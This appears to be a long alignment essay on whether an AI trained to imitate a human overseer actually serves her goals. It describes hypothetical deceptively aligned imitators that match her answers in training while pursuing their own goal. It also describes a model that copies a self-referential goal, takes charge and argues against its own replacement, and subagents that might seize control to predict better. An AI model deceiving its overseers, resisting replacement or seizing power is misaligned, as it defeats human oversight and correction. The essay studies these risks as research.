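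This assurance applies only to pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents penalized for moving away from a purely predictive model. The penalty keeps them close to that imitator, but reward can still change any of the three inputs.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument for the safety of imitators relies on a broad version of the idea that an action is reassuring if the overseer would have done the same. They argue that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that took control and allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation. When their paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that people have failed to take control because they couldn't, so there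 is no evidence about what they would do if they could. Another reader replied that most people gain little from extra wealth beyond some point and acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would share these habits. The first commenter said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted ten trillion dollars without others' broad consent, supposing they could get it and keep it. They still thought imitators were probably safe, but because imitators would lack the power to take over.

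The question is narrower for a single overseer whom the developers know well. They can choose someone careful and watch how she makes decisions. But they have only seen her decide as one person working at human speed, and a deployed imitator may run as thousands of copies at once.

### How people simulate other people

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people predict one another by a similar method. According to simulation theory, they often do, by feeding pretend versions of another person's beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and seeing what decision results (*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* (2006) gives a detailed account.

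The main rival to simulation theory is called the theory-theory. It holds that people rely on tacit rules about minds, such as the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, which corresponds to the theory-theory, or build a model of the plane and test it, which corresponds to simulation theory, where the model is one's own mind.

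In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man called Frank is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer, believes he can buy one there, and decides to go in. To predict what Frank will do, someone elsewhere imagines having the same desire and belief, and reaches an imagined decision to go in. Frank goes in, but the predictor stays where they are. Simulation theorists say that the predictor has taken their decision-making mechanism "off-line".

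Goldman thinks two more steps follow. The person first notices the imagined decision and recognizes it as a decision, and then judges that Frank will make it. Gordon thinks people can often skip these steps by imagining being Frank, as an actor becomes a character. In his view, the simulation itself then represents Frank's state of mind. This resembles Mikulik's distinction between a model that consults a simulated human and one that becomes like a human.

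Gordon (2025) still defends the simulation theory in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, arguing that people interpret others' actions by reusing their own action-planning system to form hypotheses about goals. He also proposes "agent-neutral coding" for the system's inputs. If the planning system handles inputs the same way regardless of whose they are, something outside it has to keep track of whose plan it is making.

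### Quarantine and its failures

A simulation gives the right answer only if the simulator sets aside any of their own beliefs and preferences that differ from the other person's. The literature calls this quarantine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone predicting how an acquaintance will vote thinks one candidate is obviously better, and has to suppress that preference and imagine the election with the acquaintance's tastes and opinions. Under simulation theory, quarantine should often fail because it takes effort, and people should then attribute their own states to others.

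*Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* describes how Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested this in adults. In their story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in different colours, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the containers. Some participants learned only that the violin was now in another container, while others learned that it was in the red one. All then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container. Vicki knows nothing about the move in either version, so the extra information should have made no difference, but the participants' own knowledge biased their estimates.

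Similar errors appear in simpler tasks. In the director task, a participant picks out objects on the instructions of a director who can't see all of them. The review *It's Not You, It's Me* reports that participants are often slower to find the right object when another one, visible only to them, also fits the instruction. It also reports that people project their opinions, the value they place on objects, and even their thirst onto others. Van Boven and colleagues explain such errors by saying that people first judge how they would react and then adjust for differences.

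Quarantine can also fail in the other direction. In one sandbox experiment, participants watched as an object was buried and later moved. When they searched for it themselves, they drifted towards the old location if another onlooker falsely believed it was still there. Frédérique de Vignemont and Hugo Mercier, in *Under Influence* (2016), argue that simulation theory allows for people mistaking their own beliefs for someone else's, and the reverse.

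These errors may not come from simulation. Saxe (2005) argues in *Against Simulation* that if people predicted others by running their own minds, their predictions should include the mistakes that minds like theirs make, yet people often fail to foresee each other's biases. Defenders of simulation theory answer that the process may be sound but the inputs wrong. *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* also gives evidence that people's own views intrude less when they take another person's perspective than when they apply a rule, which makes it harder to treat the intrusion as a sign of simulation. The experiments do show that a person's own knowledge can distort their predictions about someone else, whichever method they use.

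### How far the comparison applies to a trained network

Simulation theory helps us think about imitators because it separates the process of planning from the goals being planned for. If people can plan with desires they don't have, we can't infer whose goal a network's planning process serves just from finding that process.

The comparison also works well for knowledge. An imitator trained on engineering reports may have information that a bridge bearing is about to fail when the overseer doesn't. To predict her answer, it has to leave that information out of its reasoning, as Birch and Bloom's participants had to set aside what they knew about the violin. If it uses the information, it may give a better answer than she would have, and few users would complain, but it would no longer be imitating her.

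Practice seems to help people keep their own viewpoint from leaking into their reasoning about someone else's. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (2025) reports that practice with other viewpoints can eliminate the bias in a task where people respond with their hands. Imitation training gives a network a lot of similar practice, because any leak that makes an answer less like the overseer's raises the loss. But it does nothing about leaks that leave the training answers unchanged.

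The comparison is much weaker for goals. People have their own wants before they simulate anyone, and they use their decision-making mainly to run their own lives. An imitator's planning machinery may exist only because it helped to predict the overseer. Simulating her would then be the machinery's main job rather than an off-line use of it, and the model might have no wants of its own to quarantine. A proxy search or a deceptively aligned imitator does have its own goal, but showing that a model has one requires evidence about the network, which the human experiments can't provide. Language models also learn from many people, so one person's goals could leak into the simulation of another.

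Unlike a network, a person also starts out with a mind similar to the one being simulated. Daniel Dennett objected to simulation theory by imagining that he was a suspension bridge in the wind. What he imagined would depend on his knowledge of physics, so he would really be applying a theory, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are similar enough to run the same process in themselves, whereas a person and a bridge are not. A network before training is more like Dennett with his bridge, because it has to learn how the overseer thinks from examples of her answers and whatever else is in its training data. It might learn to reproduce her reasoning step by step, or it might learn a compact theory of what she chooses.

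The hardest part of the comparison is deciding when a desire is only pretend. Tooming's *Without pretense* questions whether pretend desires are a separate kind from real ones, even in people. In the café example, the decisions at least have different effects, because Frank walks in and the person simulating him doesn't. An imitator doing the overseer's job acts on the simulated decision, so this difference disappears. Whether the goal behind the decision is still the overseer's must then depend on something else, such as how the model came to have it and whether it would change if hers did.

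## Defining the difference by whose goals the search serves

Calling an imitator's inner search a simulation of the overseer could mean at least three things: that the search has the same goal as the overseer, that it gets its goal from what the model knows about her, or that the model uses the result only to work out her answer. Several of the five imitators meet some of these conditions but not others, so a developer needs to know which one to check for.

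### Match, source and use

Under the match criterion, a search is a faithful simulation if its inner objective has the same content as the overseer's goal, which is *s* − 3*h*. The proxy search fails because its objective is *s* − 2*h*, and the deceptively aligned imitator fails because its final goal is speed. The imitation-seeking optimizer also fails, since its objective is to agree with her answers and includes nothing about bridges. The habit-based imitator has no inner objective to compare.

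Match wrongly fails a faithful simulation that has estimated the overseer's weight on harm as 2 instead of 3. The simulation gets the same result as the proxy search, although it would correct its estimate after reading one of her memos. Match can also wrongly pass a proxy search, because training could happen to leave it with a weight of exactly 3 even though nothing in it refers to her.

A goal's content can also be unclear. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, compare the goal of winning a tennis match with the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They think it is very hard to tell such goals apart in general without exact definitions of both. The overseer may never have decided whether harm includes traffic in the next town, and if so, there is no exact content to match.

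A search is a faithful simulation by source if the model takes the inner objective from its representation of the overseer, so that the objective changes when the representation does. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design that does this explicitly. The agent watches a person act, estimates the reward function behind the actions, and uses its latest estimate as its own reward function. The faithful simulation passes by source even if its estimate of the overseer's weight is wrong. Both proxies fail, including the lucky one, and the habit-based imitator still has no objective to examine. The last two imitators are more complicated because each may contain a simulation of the overseer that passes, while the larger search around it fails.

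A search is a faithful simulation under the use criterion if its result reaches the output only as the answer the overseer would give. The faithful simulation passes, and the proxy search fails because any agreement with the overseer is a coincidence. The imitation-seeking optimizer passes on ordinary questions because it simulates the overseer to find her answer and then gives it. The deceptively aligned imitator looks the same as long as matching her serves its goal. It fails only because of what it would do on questions where matching her doesn't serve that goal, which makes the criterion hard to check during training.

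### Changing the overseer inside the model

The source definition is the easiest to turn into a test. Suppose an engineer can find the part of the model that represents the overseer's goals, *G*, and overwrite it. Let *A*(*x*) be the option that the inner search selects from a menu *x*. Let *H*(*x*; *g*) be what the overseer would select from that menu if her goal were *g* and her beliefs and habits of thought stayed the same. The search is a faithful simulation by source if

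*A*(*x* | do(*G* = *g*)) = *H*(*x*; *g*)

for every menu *x* and every goal *g* she might have. The do() notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that somebody sets *G* to *g* from outside and leaves everything else alone. Giving the model a new memo from the overseer would be a weaker test, because the memo could change the answer by some path that doesn't go through *G*. *H* includes her beliefs and habits because a plan depends on more than its goal, and because she may stop after reading four schedules.

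*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets it 70% of the time. If someone changes that probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

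Kenton and colleagues' test changes what actions lead to, while the source test changes the represented goal and leaves the world as it is. They also note that a trained policy with frozen parameters usually fails their test, because it would adapt only if retrained. They therefore treat the training process as the agent. An imitator could be in the same position. If its objective would change only after retraining on the overseer's new answers, then the training process, not the model, tracks her goals.

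Suppose the engineer edits *G* so that the model represents the overseer as indifferent to harm, which makes her represented score *s* alone. On the training menu of (5, 0), (6, 1) and (2, 0), the faithful simulation now scores the schedules 5, 6 and 2, so it chooses (6, 1) instead of (5, 0). The proxy search still computes *s* − 2*h* and chooses (5, 0). The lucky proxy also still chooses (5, 0).

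On the new menu of (5, 0) and (10, 2), the edited simulation and the original proxy search both return (10, 2), so an engineer who looked only at answers after the edit would see no difference. But before the edit, the simulation returned (5, 0), while the proxy search already returned (10, 2).

The engineer also needs a good reason to think that *G* represents the overseer. The lucky proxy stores its weight of 3 somewhere too, and overwriting that number with 0 would move its answer to (6, 1). A representation of the overseer should affect both the choice of schedule and the model's other predictions about her, such as how she would reply to a resident complaining about noise. If the edit changes the schedules but not the predicted reply, the engineer has probably found the search's own weight.

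A badly chosen edit can also mislead. Researchers often choose which part of a network to edit by training for edits that produce the expected output. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing a part found this way often changes the output more than replacing the whole internal state does. Such an edit might make a model answer (6, 1) even if it normally gets its objective from somewhere else. The paper's comparison case is copying the whole state from another run, which here could be one where the overseer's memos actually describe her as indifferent to harm.

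*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies a test of this kind to models that watch a simulated agent move and infer its goal. The researchers edit the belief and desire that the model attributes to the agent, and record which goal the model then predicts. They also put the simulated agent into the same edited state of mind and let it choose a goal. They count how often the predicted and chosen goals match, and compare this with how often they match after the goals are shuffled. They warn that attributing goals accurately isn't enough to show that a model has a separate representation that plays this causal role.

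These researchers get the right-hand side of the formula from the simulated agent. Nobody can set a real overseer's concern for harm to zero and watch what she does, so her *H* has to come from what people know about her or from her own guesses.

### Every layer that affects the answer

The deceptively aligned imitator also changes its answer. It simulates the overseer to find out what to say, so after the edit it predicts that she will answer (6, 1) and gives that answer to avoid a mismatch. That answer also best serves its own goal, which is speed. A more revealing edit makes the model represent her as wanting the slowest schedule. The deceptively aligned imitator then predicts that she will answer (2, 0) and gives that answer, even though it ranks last by its own goal.

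The simulation inside this imitator gets its goal from the model's representation of the overseer. But a second selection process decides whether to output the simulated answer, and it ranks possible answers by their effect on speed. Editing the overseer's represented goals would not change that standard. So the engineer has to check where the standard comes from at every layer of selection, including this one.

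A different edit can reach the second layer. Suppose the engineer leaves the overseer's represented goals alone and makes the model believe that nobody will notice a mismatch and that gradient descent won't change the parameters in response. The table gives each imitator's answer on the training menu, with its goal otherwise unchanged.

| Imitator | No edit | Model represents her as indifferent to harm | Model expects no consequences from a mismatch |
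|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-based | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Faithful simulation | (5, 0) | (6, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Proxy search | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Imitation-seeking optimizer | (5, 0) | (6, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Deceptively aligned imitator | (5, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |

Neither edit separates the faithful simulation from the imitation-seeking optimizer, but the two systems still differ at the second layer. The imitation-seeking optimizer ranks its possible outputs by agreement with the overseer, and would do so whatever the model represented her as wanting. To tell the systems apart by their answers, an engineer would have to change what counts as a match without changing the overseer's goals, for example by making the model predict a typing error in the recorded answer.

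A better version of the source definition therefore applies to the whole model. The model must contain at least one search, and every standard that can change the answer must come from its representation of the overseer's goals. Of the five, only the faithful simulation meets both conditions.

A faithful simulation can have a second layer of selection. The overseer might draft an answer and then reconsider it because the council would reject it, and an accurate simulation would include this check. The check is consistent with faithful simulation as long as its standard also follows her represented goals. A simpler faithful simulation has no second selection, because a fixed path carries the simulated answer to the output. Gradient descent selected that path during training, and no further selection happens along it when the model runs.

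The stronger definition is harder to confirm because it also requires that no other standard is at work. An engineer who has examined two layers can't rule out a third, and in a real network the layers may not be separate.

### How training could produce each kind

The three definitions closely resemble three routes by which, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a learned optimizer could come to fit its training objective. They expect a model trained for a long time on varied tasks to have learned that objective in some way. In internalization, training adjusts the model's inner objective until it agrees with the training objective. In corrigible alignment, the model learns about the training objective as a fact about its situation, and training changes the inner objective to "point to" that knowledge. In deceptive alignment, the model has the same knowledge but keeps a goal of its own.

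Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses an analogy from safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says, and he studies it to learn what that is. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell.

Internalization would lead the model to meet the match criterion, because after enough training its parameters would hold the formula *s* − 3*h* itself. Corrigible alignment corresponds to the source criterion, because the model ranks schedules by whatever it currently believes the overseer wants. A deceptively aligned model can meet the use criterion throughout training and fail it later.

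The correspondence is loose in one respect. An imitator is trained to match the overseer's answers, so a model whose objective literally points to that training objective is an imitation-seeking optimizer. It is a faithful simulation only if its objective points to her goals instead. Hubinger allows in his talk that a simple objective, such as predicting the world, might be quite easy for a model to learn perfectly. For an imitator, that objective would be matching the overseer's answers.

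Hubinger and colleagues also note that an internalized objective has to be complete when training ends, while a model that points to its knowledge can fill in details from its input. In their account, a preference for short programs may therefore favour the pointer, but a preference for fast programs favours internalization because the model spends no time working out the objective. Distillation aims for a fast model, so it may favour a stored copy of the overseer's goal over one that updates when her goal changes.

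The pointer also requires a good model of what it points to, which is one of the requirements for deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think that once the model has this knowledge and meets their other conditions for deception, it will probably become deceptively aligned before training can install the pointer. After that, training puts little pressure on the model to develop the pointer, because the model already behaves as though it had one.

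In the talk, a pointer replaces a proxy when the model's knowledge of its task becomes better than the proxy. An imitator might rank schedules by *s* − 2*h* even though it has learned from the overseer's memos that her weight on *h* is 3. On menus where the two weights give different answers, the imitator has a lower loss if it uses the learned weight, so gradient descent shifts control to the learned weight.

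But the pointer can pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, and mentions a model that learns to follow "whatever the human sitting in that chair says". Suppose the overseer always sits at a certain desk during training, and later a deputy with a weight of 1 takes her place. On the new menu, the deputy scores the schedules 5 and 8, so a model that points to the person at the desk chooses (10, 2), whereas the overseer would have chosen (5, 0). The model gets its objective from a person, but editing its representation of the overseer no longer has an effect.

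### Goals that mention their owner

Some goals refer to the person who has them. Suppose the overseer also wants to stay in charge of bridge repairs, so that her score is *s* − 3*h* + 4*c*, where *c* is 1 if "I stay in charge" is true and 0 otherwise. If training copies this goal into a model, it is unclear whether "I" should mean the overseer or the model.

Philosophers call thoughts like this *de se*, or about oneself as oneself. In the copy, "I" could stand for the overseer, for the model, or for whoever fits some description, such as "the official who approves bridge repairs". All three readings can lead to the same answers in training, when the overseer is the only one who fits the description. If the city then gives the model her job, the description fits the model, so "I" stands for the model on the third reading as well as the second.

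In one menu, neither option causes harm. The first has a speed of 6 and leaves the overseer in charge, and the second has a speed of 5 and puts the model in charge permanently. The overseer scores these 10 and 5 and picks the first. A model that uses the same formula but takes "I" to mean itself scores them 6 and 9 and picks the second.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a milder example. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, but nobody wants a robot that wants coffee for itself. The paper instead defines a two-player game in which the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so the robot does well when the human gets coffee. A discussion under *On my AI Fable*, an essay about this kind of reference, attributes the problem to the plan to "learn human values and then want that", not to merely learning what people want.

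The model that wants to be in charge fails match only if the content of a goal includes whom the goal is about. If match compares formulas, the model passes. It also passes a loose version of source, which requires only that the objective change when the representation does. If an engineer edits the overseer's represented desire to stay in charge from 4 to 0, the model scores the options 6 and 5 and switches to the first, so its objective depends on its representation of her. The model fails the formula for source, because *H* gives the first option even before the edit. It also fails use, because the second option, its original choice, isn't the answer she would give.

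None of the definitions helps when the overseer's own answer is the problem. Suppose that during training someone asks her whether the city should replace her with a younger engineer, and she says no. Later, someone asks the deployed model whether the city should replace it with a newer system. An accurate simulation of her may well say no, for her reasons, so the model would argue against its own replacement.

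### When the overseer changes her mind

Suppose residents convince the overseer that a short, noisy closure is better than a long, quiet one, and her weight on harm falls from 3 to 1.5. On the new menu, she now scores (5, 0) at 5 and (10, 2) at 7, so she chooses (10, 2). A model with a stored copy of *s* − 3*h* still chooses (5, 0), while a model that reads her goal from its representation of her switches to (10, 2) once it learns of the change.

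Under the match definition, the stored copy stopped being a faithful simulation when she talked to the residents, although nothing in the model changed. If her weight had fallen to 2 instead, the original proxy search would have become a faithful simulation. Match therefore describes how a model and a person happen to agree at one time, and is little guide to whether they will keep agreeing. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about internalization: a model whose objective already agrees with the training objective has no incentive to change its objective when new information comes in.

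Source still holds in this case, even if the model never receives the news, because the formula concerns what the search does with the represented goal, not whether the representation is up to date. Use is less definite here, since "the answer the overseer would give" could mean her answer today or her answer when the developers recorded the training data.

Following the overseer's current views isn't always better, though. If she changes her mind because a contractor has bribed her, the model that follows her changes its answer too, while the stored copy keeps recommending what she used to think was best. Developers who trust the overseer as she was during training might therefore prefer the stored copy, but they would have to get her goal right before training ended.

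### One search serving two goals

A single search can also mix the overseer's goal with another. Suppose a model ranks schedules by the average of her represented score, *s* − *wh*, and its own goal, *s*. That average is *s* − (*w*/2)*h*. When *w* is 3, it is *s* − 1.5*h*, so the model picks (5, 0) from the training menu and (10, 2) from the new one.

This model responds to the first edit just as the faithful simulation does. With *w* set to 0, it ranks by speed alone and moves to (6, 1) on the training menu. An engineer who stopped there would conclude that its goal is the overseer's. With *w* set to 1.2, the overseer would score the three schedules 5, 4.8 and 2 and choose (5, 0), but the model scores them 5, 5.4 and 2 and chooses (6, 1). The formula has to hold for every goal the overseer might have because a single edit can fail to reveal a mixture like this.

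Source also has a natural graded version. If the engineer raises the represented weight by 1, the weight in the inner objective rises by 1 in the faithful simulation, by 0.5 in the mixed search, and not at all in the proxy search. Match shows only that *s* − 1.5*h* differs from *s* − 3*h*, and would give the same result for a proxy search with a fixed weight of 1.5. The mixed search fails Use because its result reaches the output as a compromise between the overseer's goal and another, even on menus where the compromise happens to be her answer.

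Hubinger and colleagues expect that a model trying to serve both its own objective and the training objective will not stay that way, because it performs worse in training than a model that serves only the training objective. As the model becomes more competent, they expect it either to become properly aligned or to stop pursuing its own objective in the short term and cooperate fully with training in order to deceive. Training on menus like the new one would push the mixed search toward one of these outcomes, since its answer there differs from the overseer's.

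### Models that agree on every input

Suppose two imitators give the same answer to every possible input, including news that the overseer has changed her mind and proof that training is over, but one runs a faithful simulation and the other works differently. For a functionalist, in the sense that matters here, having a goal just is responding to situations in a certain way. On this view, a model's responses alone determine whose goal it serves, so the two imitators don't differ in whose goal they serve.

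The forum post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* similarly argues that, for safety, a model that searches is as concerning as one that steers towards the same result without searching, if both are equally effective. It also describes a continuum from brute-force search, through methods like calculus that find a solution directly, to lookup tables, and suggests there may be no need to decide where search ends. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether researchers study behaviour or a model's internals. In their view, saying that a system has a goal indicates how well a formal description fits it.

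This objection applies most strongly to match. Suppose a model gives harm a weight of 6 but believes that every schedule causes half as much harm as the overseer thinks. It scores (10, 2) as 10 − 6 × 1 = 4, the same as her 10 − 3 × 2, and their scores agree on every other schedule too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. It also asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other. If they must, the weight of 6 may just be her weight of 3 in different units, and match still works once someone has translated the variables. If not, there may be no fact about whether the two goals have the same content.

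Hubinger and colleagues avoid some of this by separating the inner objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They think even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Restating match in terms of behavioral objectives would satisfy the functionalist, but it would also remove the difference between the faithful simulation and anything else that always gives the overseer's answers.

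The two models still differ in source, because an edit to *G* isn't an input. Overwriting the overseer's represented goals changes the faithful simulation's answers, while a lookup table has no such representation to overwrite. This difference can matter in practice if training continues. Suppose developers retrain both models on three new answers that the overseer gave after her weight fell to 1.5. The simulation may revise one estimate and give her new answers on menus it hasn't seen, while the table changes only three entries. The models agreed on every input before the retraining but disagree afterwards. A functionalist can accept this by counting responses to edits and retraining among the responses that matter, which answers the objection to source.

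Whether a model stores a goal also matters even if we ultimately care only about behaviour. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that there is little reason to expect a system without an explicitly represented objective to go wrong in the same direction in many different situations. A model with a stored goal of speed would go wrong consistently, and someone who knew about the goal could predict how.

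The definition based on use needs no change to meet the objection, provided that it covers every input. If a deceptively aligned imitator would give the overseer's answer even when nobody could ever check or correct it, its separate goal would never affect anything it did.

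## An optimizer whose goal is to imitate

An optimizer that aims to imitate the overseer has a goal of its own. It might do something harmful in order to predict her better, even though matching her looks like a harmless goal.

### Choosing what to think about

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter restate it as the attention director argument. Predicting a person very accurately sometimes requires deciding what to think about. A model with limited time to predict the overseer's answer needs some way to choose between, for example, working through the July traffic and rereading her old memos. Those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that first gains complete control over humanity and directs all available resources to the goal. The part of the model that chooses its thoughts will therefore recognize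 this possibility and take control.

Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent. They first object to the word "most", because control mainly helps with long projects and a prediction is due almost immediately. A subagent with one second to predict "August" gains nothing from computers it could seize next year.

In their main reply, they compare two models the subagent could have of what its actions affect. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation it is part of. Attending to the memos makes the prediction more accurate, and nothing that happens after the computation ends matters. In Model M, its choices also change the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. The subagent knows a lot about Earth in both cases, because that knowledge helps it predict people who live there, but only Model M connects its own actions to Earth.

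The two models fit the subagent's experience equally well, because engineers build computers so that a running program has no outside effects until it produces its output. Model N is simpler, so Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to use it. Under Model N, none of the subagent's available actions affects humanity.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M is more complex than a good model of Earth, even though a good model of Earth already includes the computer. That model includes at most what the subagent actually does. To choose, the subagent must also evaluate options it won't take, which means imagining a change to one particular computer and working out what follows. The rule that links each option to such a change isn't part of physics, so it adds to the model's complexity. Cohen and Hutter also consider side channels, in which a calculation disturbs the hardware and so affects the outside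 world. A subagent that has never seen this happen has no reason to try to cause it.

The extra complexity may be small, because Model M may need little more than a pointer to the right machine. A model that predicts programmers already has to reason about what would happen if a computer did something different, and training text now includes many descriptions of language models and the companies that run them.

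But even a short pointer matters when there is little to gain. If the pointer takes 20 bits, Model M starts with about a millionth of Model N's weight. A model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.2, so even control of the whole world couldn't reduce its loss by more than that. Multiplying that reduction by one in a million gives an expected gain so small that rereading a memo is almost certainly a better use of the time.

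This calculation assumes that the subagent cares only about the current prediction. The loss scores each prediction separately, so training doesn't reward caring about later ones, but it doesn't penalize that either as long as the answers stay the same. A subagent that wanted accurate predictions for the next century would have much more to gain from control, and Model N would leave out most of what that subagent cared about.

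The premise about outside effects also depends on how developers use the model. It holds for a network that only reads a question and returns an answer, but not for a model that can run code or email the overseer's colleagues before answering. For that model, asking a colleague for the traffic records is both a choice about what to think about and an action in the world, so the model has direct evidence for something like Model M. The rebuttal seems sound for the sealed imitator that Cohen and Hutter describe, but much weaker for an imitator that uses tools.

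### Imitating Bob

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, posted on LessWrong as evhub (2021), Hubinger argued for deliberately building an optimizer of this kind. He proposed looking for a simple class of agents that can do everything we want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. His best guess was a myopic agent, whose objective depends on its next action and not on the action's long-term consequences.

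In the comments, Edouard Harris restated the proposal as a story about Bob, a smart man whom everyone trusts. If developers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, they could give him a million subjective years to work out how to make AI safe. They can't do that, so they train a model to reproduce Bob's behaviour and speed up the model instead. Yudkowsky replied that the copies would be imperfect, and deadly if scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

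Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky about this version of the plan. He thought training on Bob's behaviour, with no other guarantees, would probably produce a proxy search. He considered such a search unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train.

He also didn't think it would be enough for a model to really be trying to imitate Bob, or a team of Bobs, because most kinds of agent with that goal would acquire harmful instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power to simulate Bob better. But he claimed that some fairly simple kinds of agent would imitate a safe target safely. They would need an objective defined over their own outputs and a fixed boundary between themselves and the world.

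The bridge office example shows what the first of these does. Suppose the overseer answers one scheduling question a day for ten days, and says August with probability 3/4 each time. On the first day, the model can answer "August", or it can output a memo that doesn't match her answer that day but persuades her to say August every day afterward. If the model's objective is to maximize matches over all ten days, it does better by writing the memo and then answering "August" on the other nine days, which gives 9 expected matches, than by answering "August" throughout, which gives 7.5. If its objective is only to match her answer with its current output, it does better by answering "August", which gives 0.75 expected matches, than by writing the memo, which gives 0.

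Hubinger and Mark Xu call the second kind of agent time-limited myopic in their post *Open Problems in Myopia*. Such an agent never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. They also warn that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe.

Hubinger calls the boundary Cartesian, and says it is robust if the agent keeps essentially the same concept of its actions and observations whatever facts it learns. Suppose the model learns that a clerk copies its answers into a ledger, which the developers compare with the overseer's answers. If the boundary is robust, the model still thinks of its output as just the text it produces. If it starts to think of the ledger entry as its output instead, it has a reason to influence the clerk.

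Yudkowsky asked why a boundary would stop an agent from trying to get more computing power. Hubinger said that the agent's objective would stop it, not the boundary. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with many different goals to pursue the same means, disappears when objectives concern histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world.

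That is somewhat reassuring, but a result about objectives in general doesn't establish which actions best serve one particular objective. If the model can act before it gives the output that counts, more computing power might still help it match its target.

### A decision theory that ignores influence on other agents

Hubinger acknowledged some remaining problems, such as an agent creating other agents that lack its limits. As evidence that these problems were solvable, he pointed to a decision theory he had developed with Adam Shimi. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) wanted to rule out deception but had no good definition of it, so they tried to rule out something broader. A short time horizon wasn't enough, and they cite work by David Krueger and colleagues showing that an agent that gives future rewards no weight can still have incentives for non-myopic behaviour.

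LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. Ordinary causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent does the same, except that it evaluates each action as if the action had no influence on any other agent's decision. It needs a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what, and labels that mark which points in the diagram are agents' decisions. For the memo example, the paths from the model's first output are:

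- first output → first day's score
- first output → papers on the overseer's desk → her later decisions → later scores

The agent finds every path from its present decision to another decision and cuts the last link in each. Here, the last link runs from the papers to the overseer's later decisions. The model still expects the memo to reach her desk, but it evaluates the memo as if reading it wouldn't change her decisions. The rule also covers the model's own later decisions, so it can't treat today's output as a way to change what it does tomorrow.

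The agent then has to assign the overseer's later decisions a probability that doesn't depend on what the model chooses now, so it averages over a fixed prior about its own choice. If that prior is 90% for "August" and 10% for the memo, the agent puts her chance of saying August on each later day at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775.

Finally, it chooses the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram. Even if its goal is to get as many matches as possible over all ten days, "August" now scores 0.75 + 9 × 0.775 = 7.725, while the memo scores 0 + 9 × 0.775 = 6.975. The later days add the same amount to both options, so the prior doesn't affect the choice.

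Shimi and Hubinger apply the cuts only when the agent decides what to do. The agent can still learn and update an accurate model of the world, including how its outputs influence people.

LCDT would also expose an agent with a bad goal. The deceptively aligned imitator, whose only objective is speed, gives the overseer's answer of (5, 0) in training because it predicts that a mismatch would change its parameters and therefore its later decisions. If it used LCDT, it would ignore that effect and answer (6, 1) immediately, and the developers could correct it. Hubinger said in the comments that LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training, not that the agent is aligned.

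LCDT makes an agent useless for many jobs. The agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it chooses actions as if asking had no effect on what the person does. If its objective is to get the overseer's approval, it is indifferent between all its answers.

### Simulating a tree of consulting humans

An imitator can avoid this drawback, because the answer it has to match needn't depend on its output. Shimi and Hubinger mainly want to use LCDT to imitate HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealized form of iterated amplification. In HCH, the overseer can ask questions of copies of herself, who can ask further copies, and so on. With five copies for each person and two levels below the overseer, the tree contains thirty-one people.

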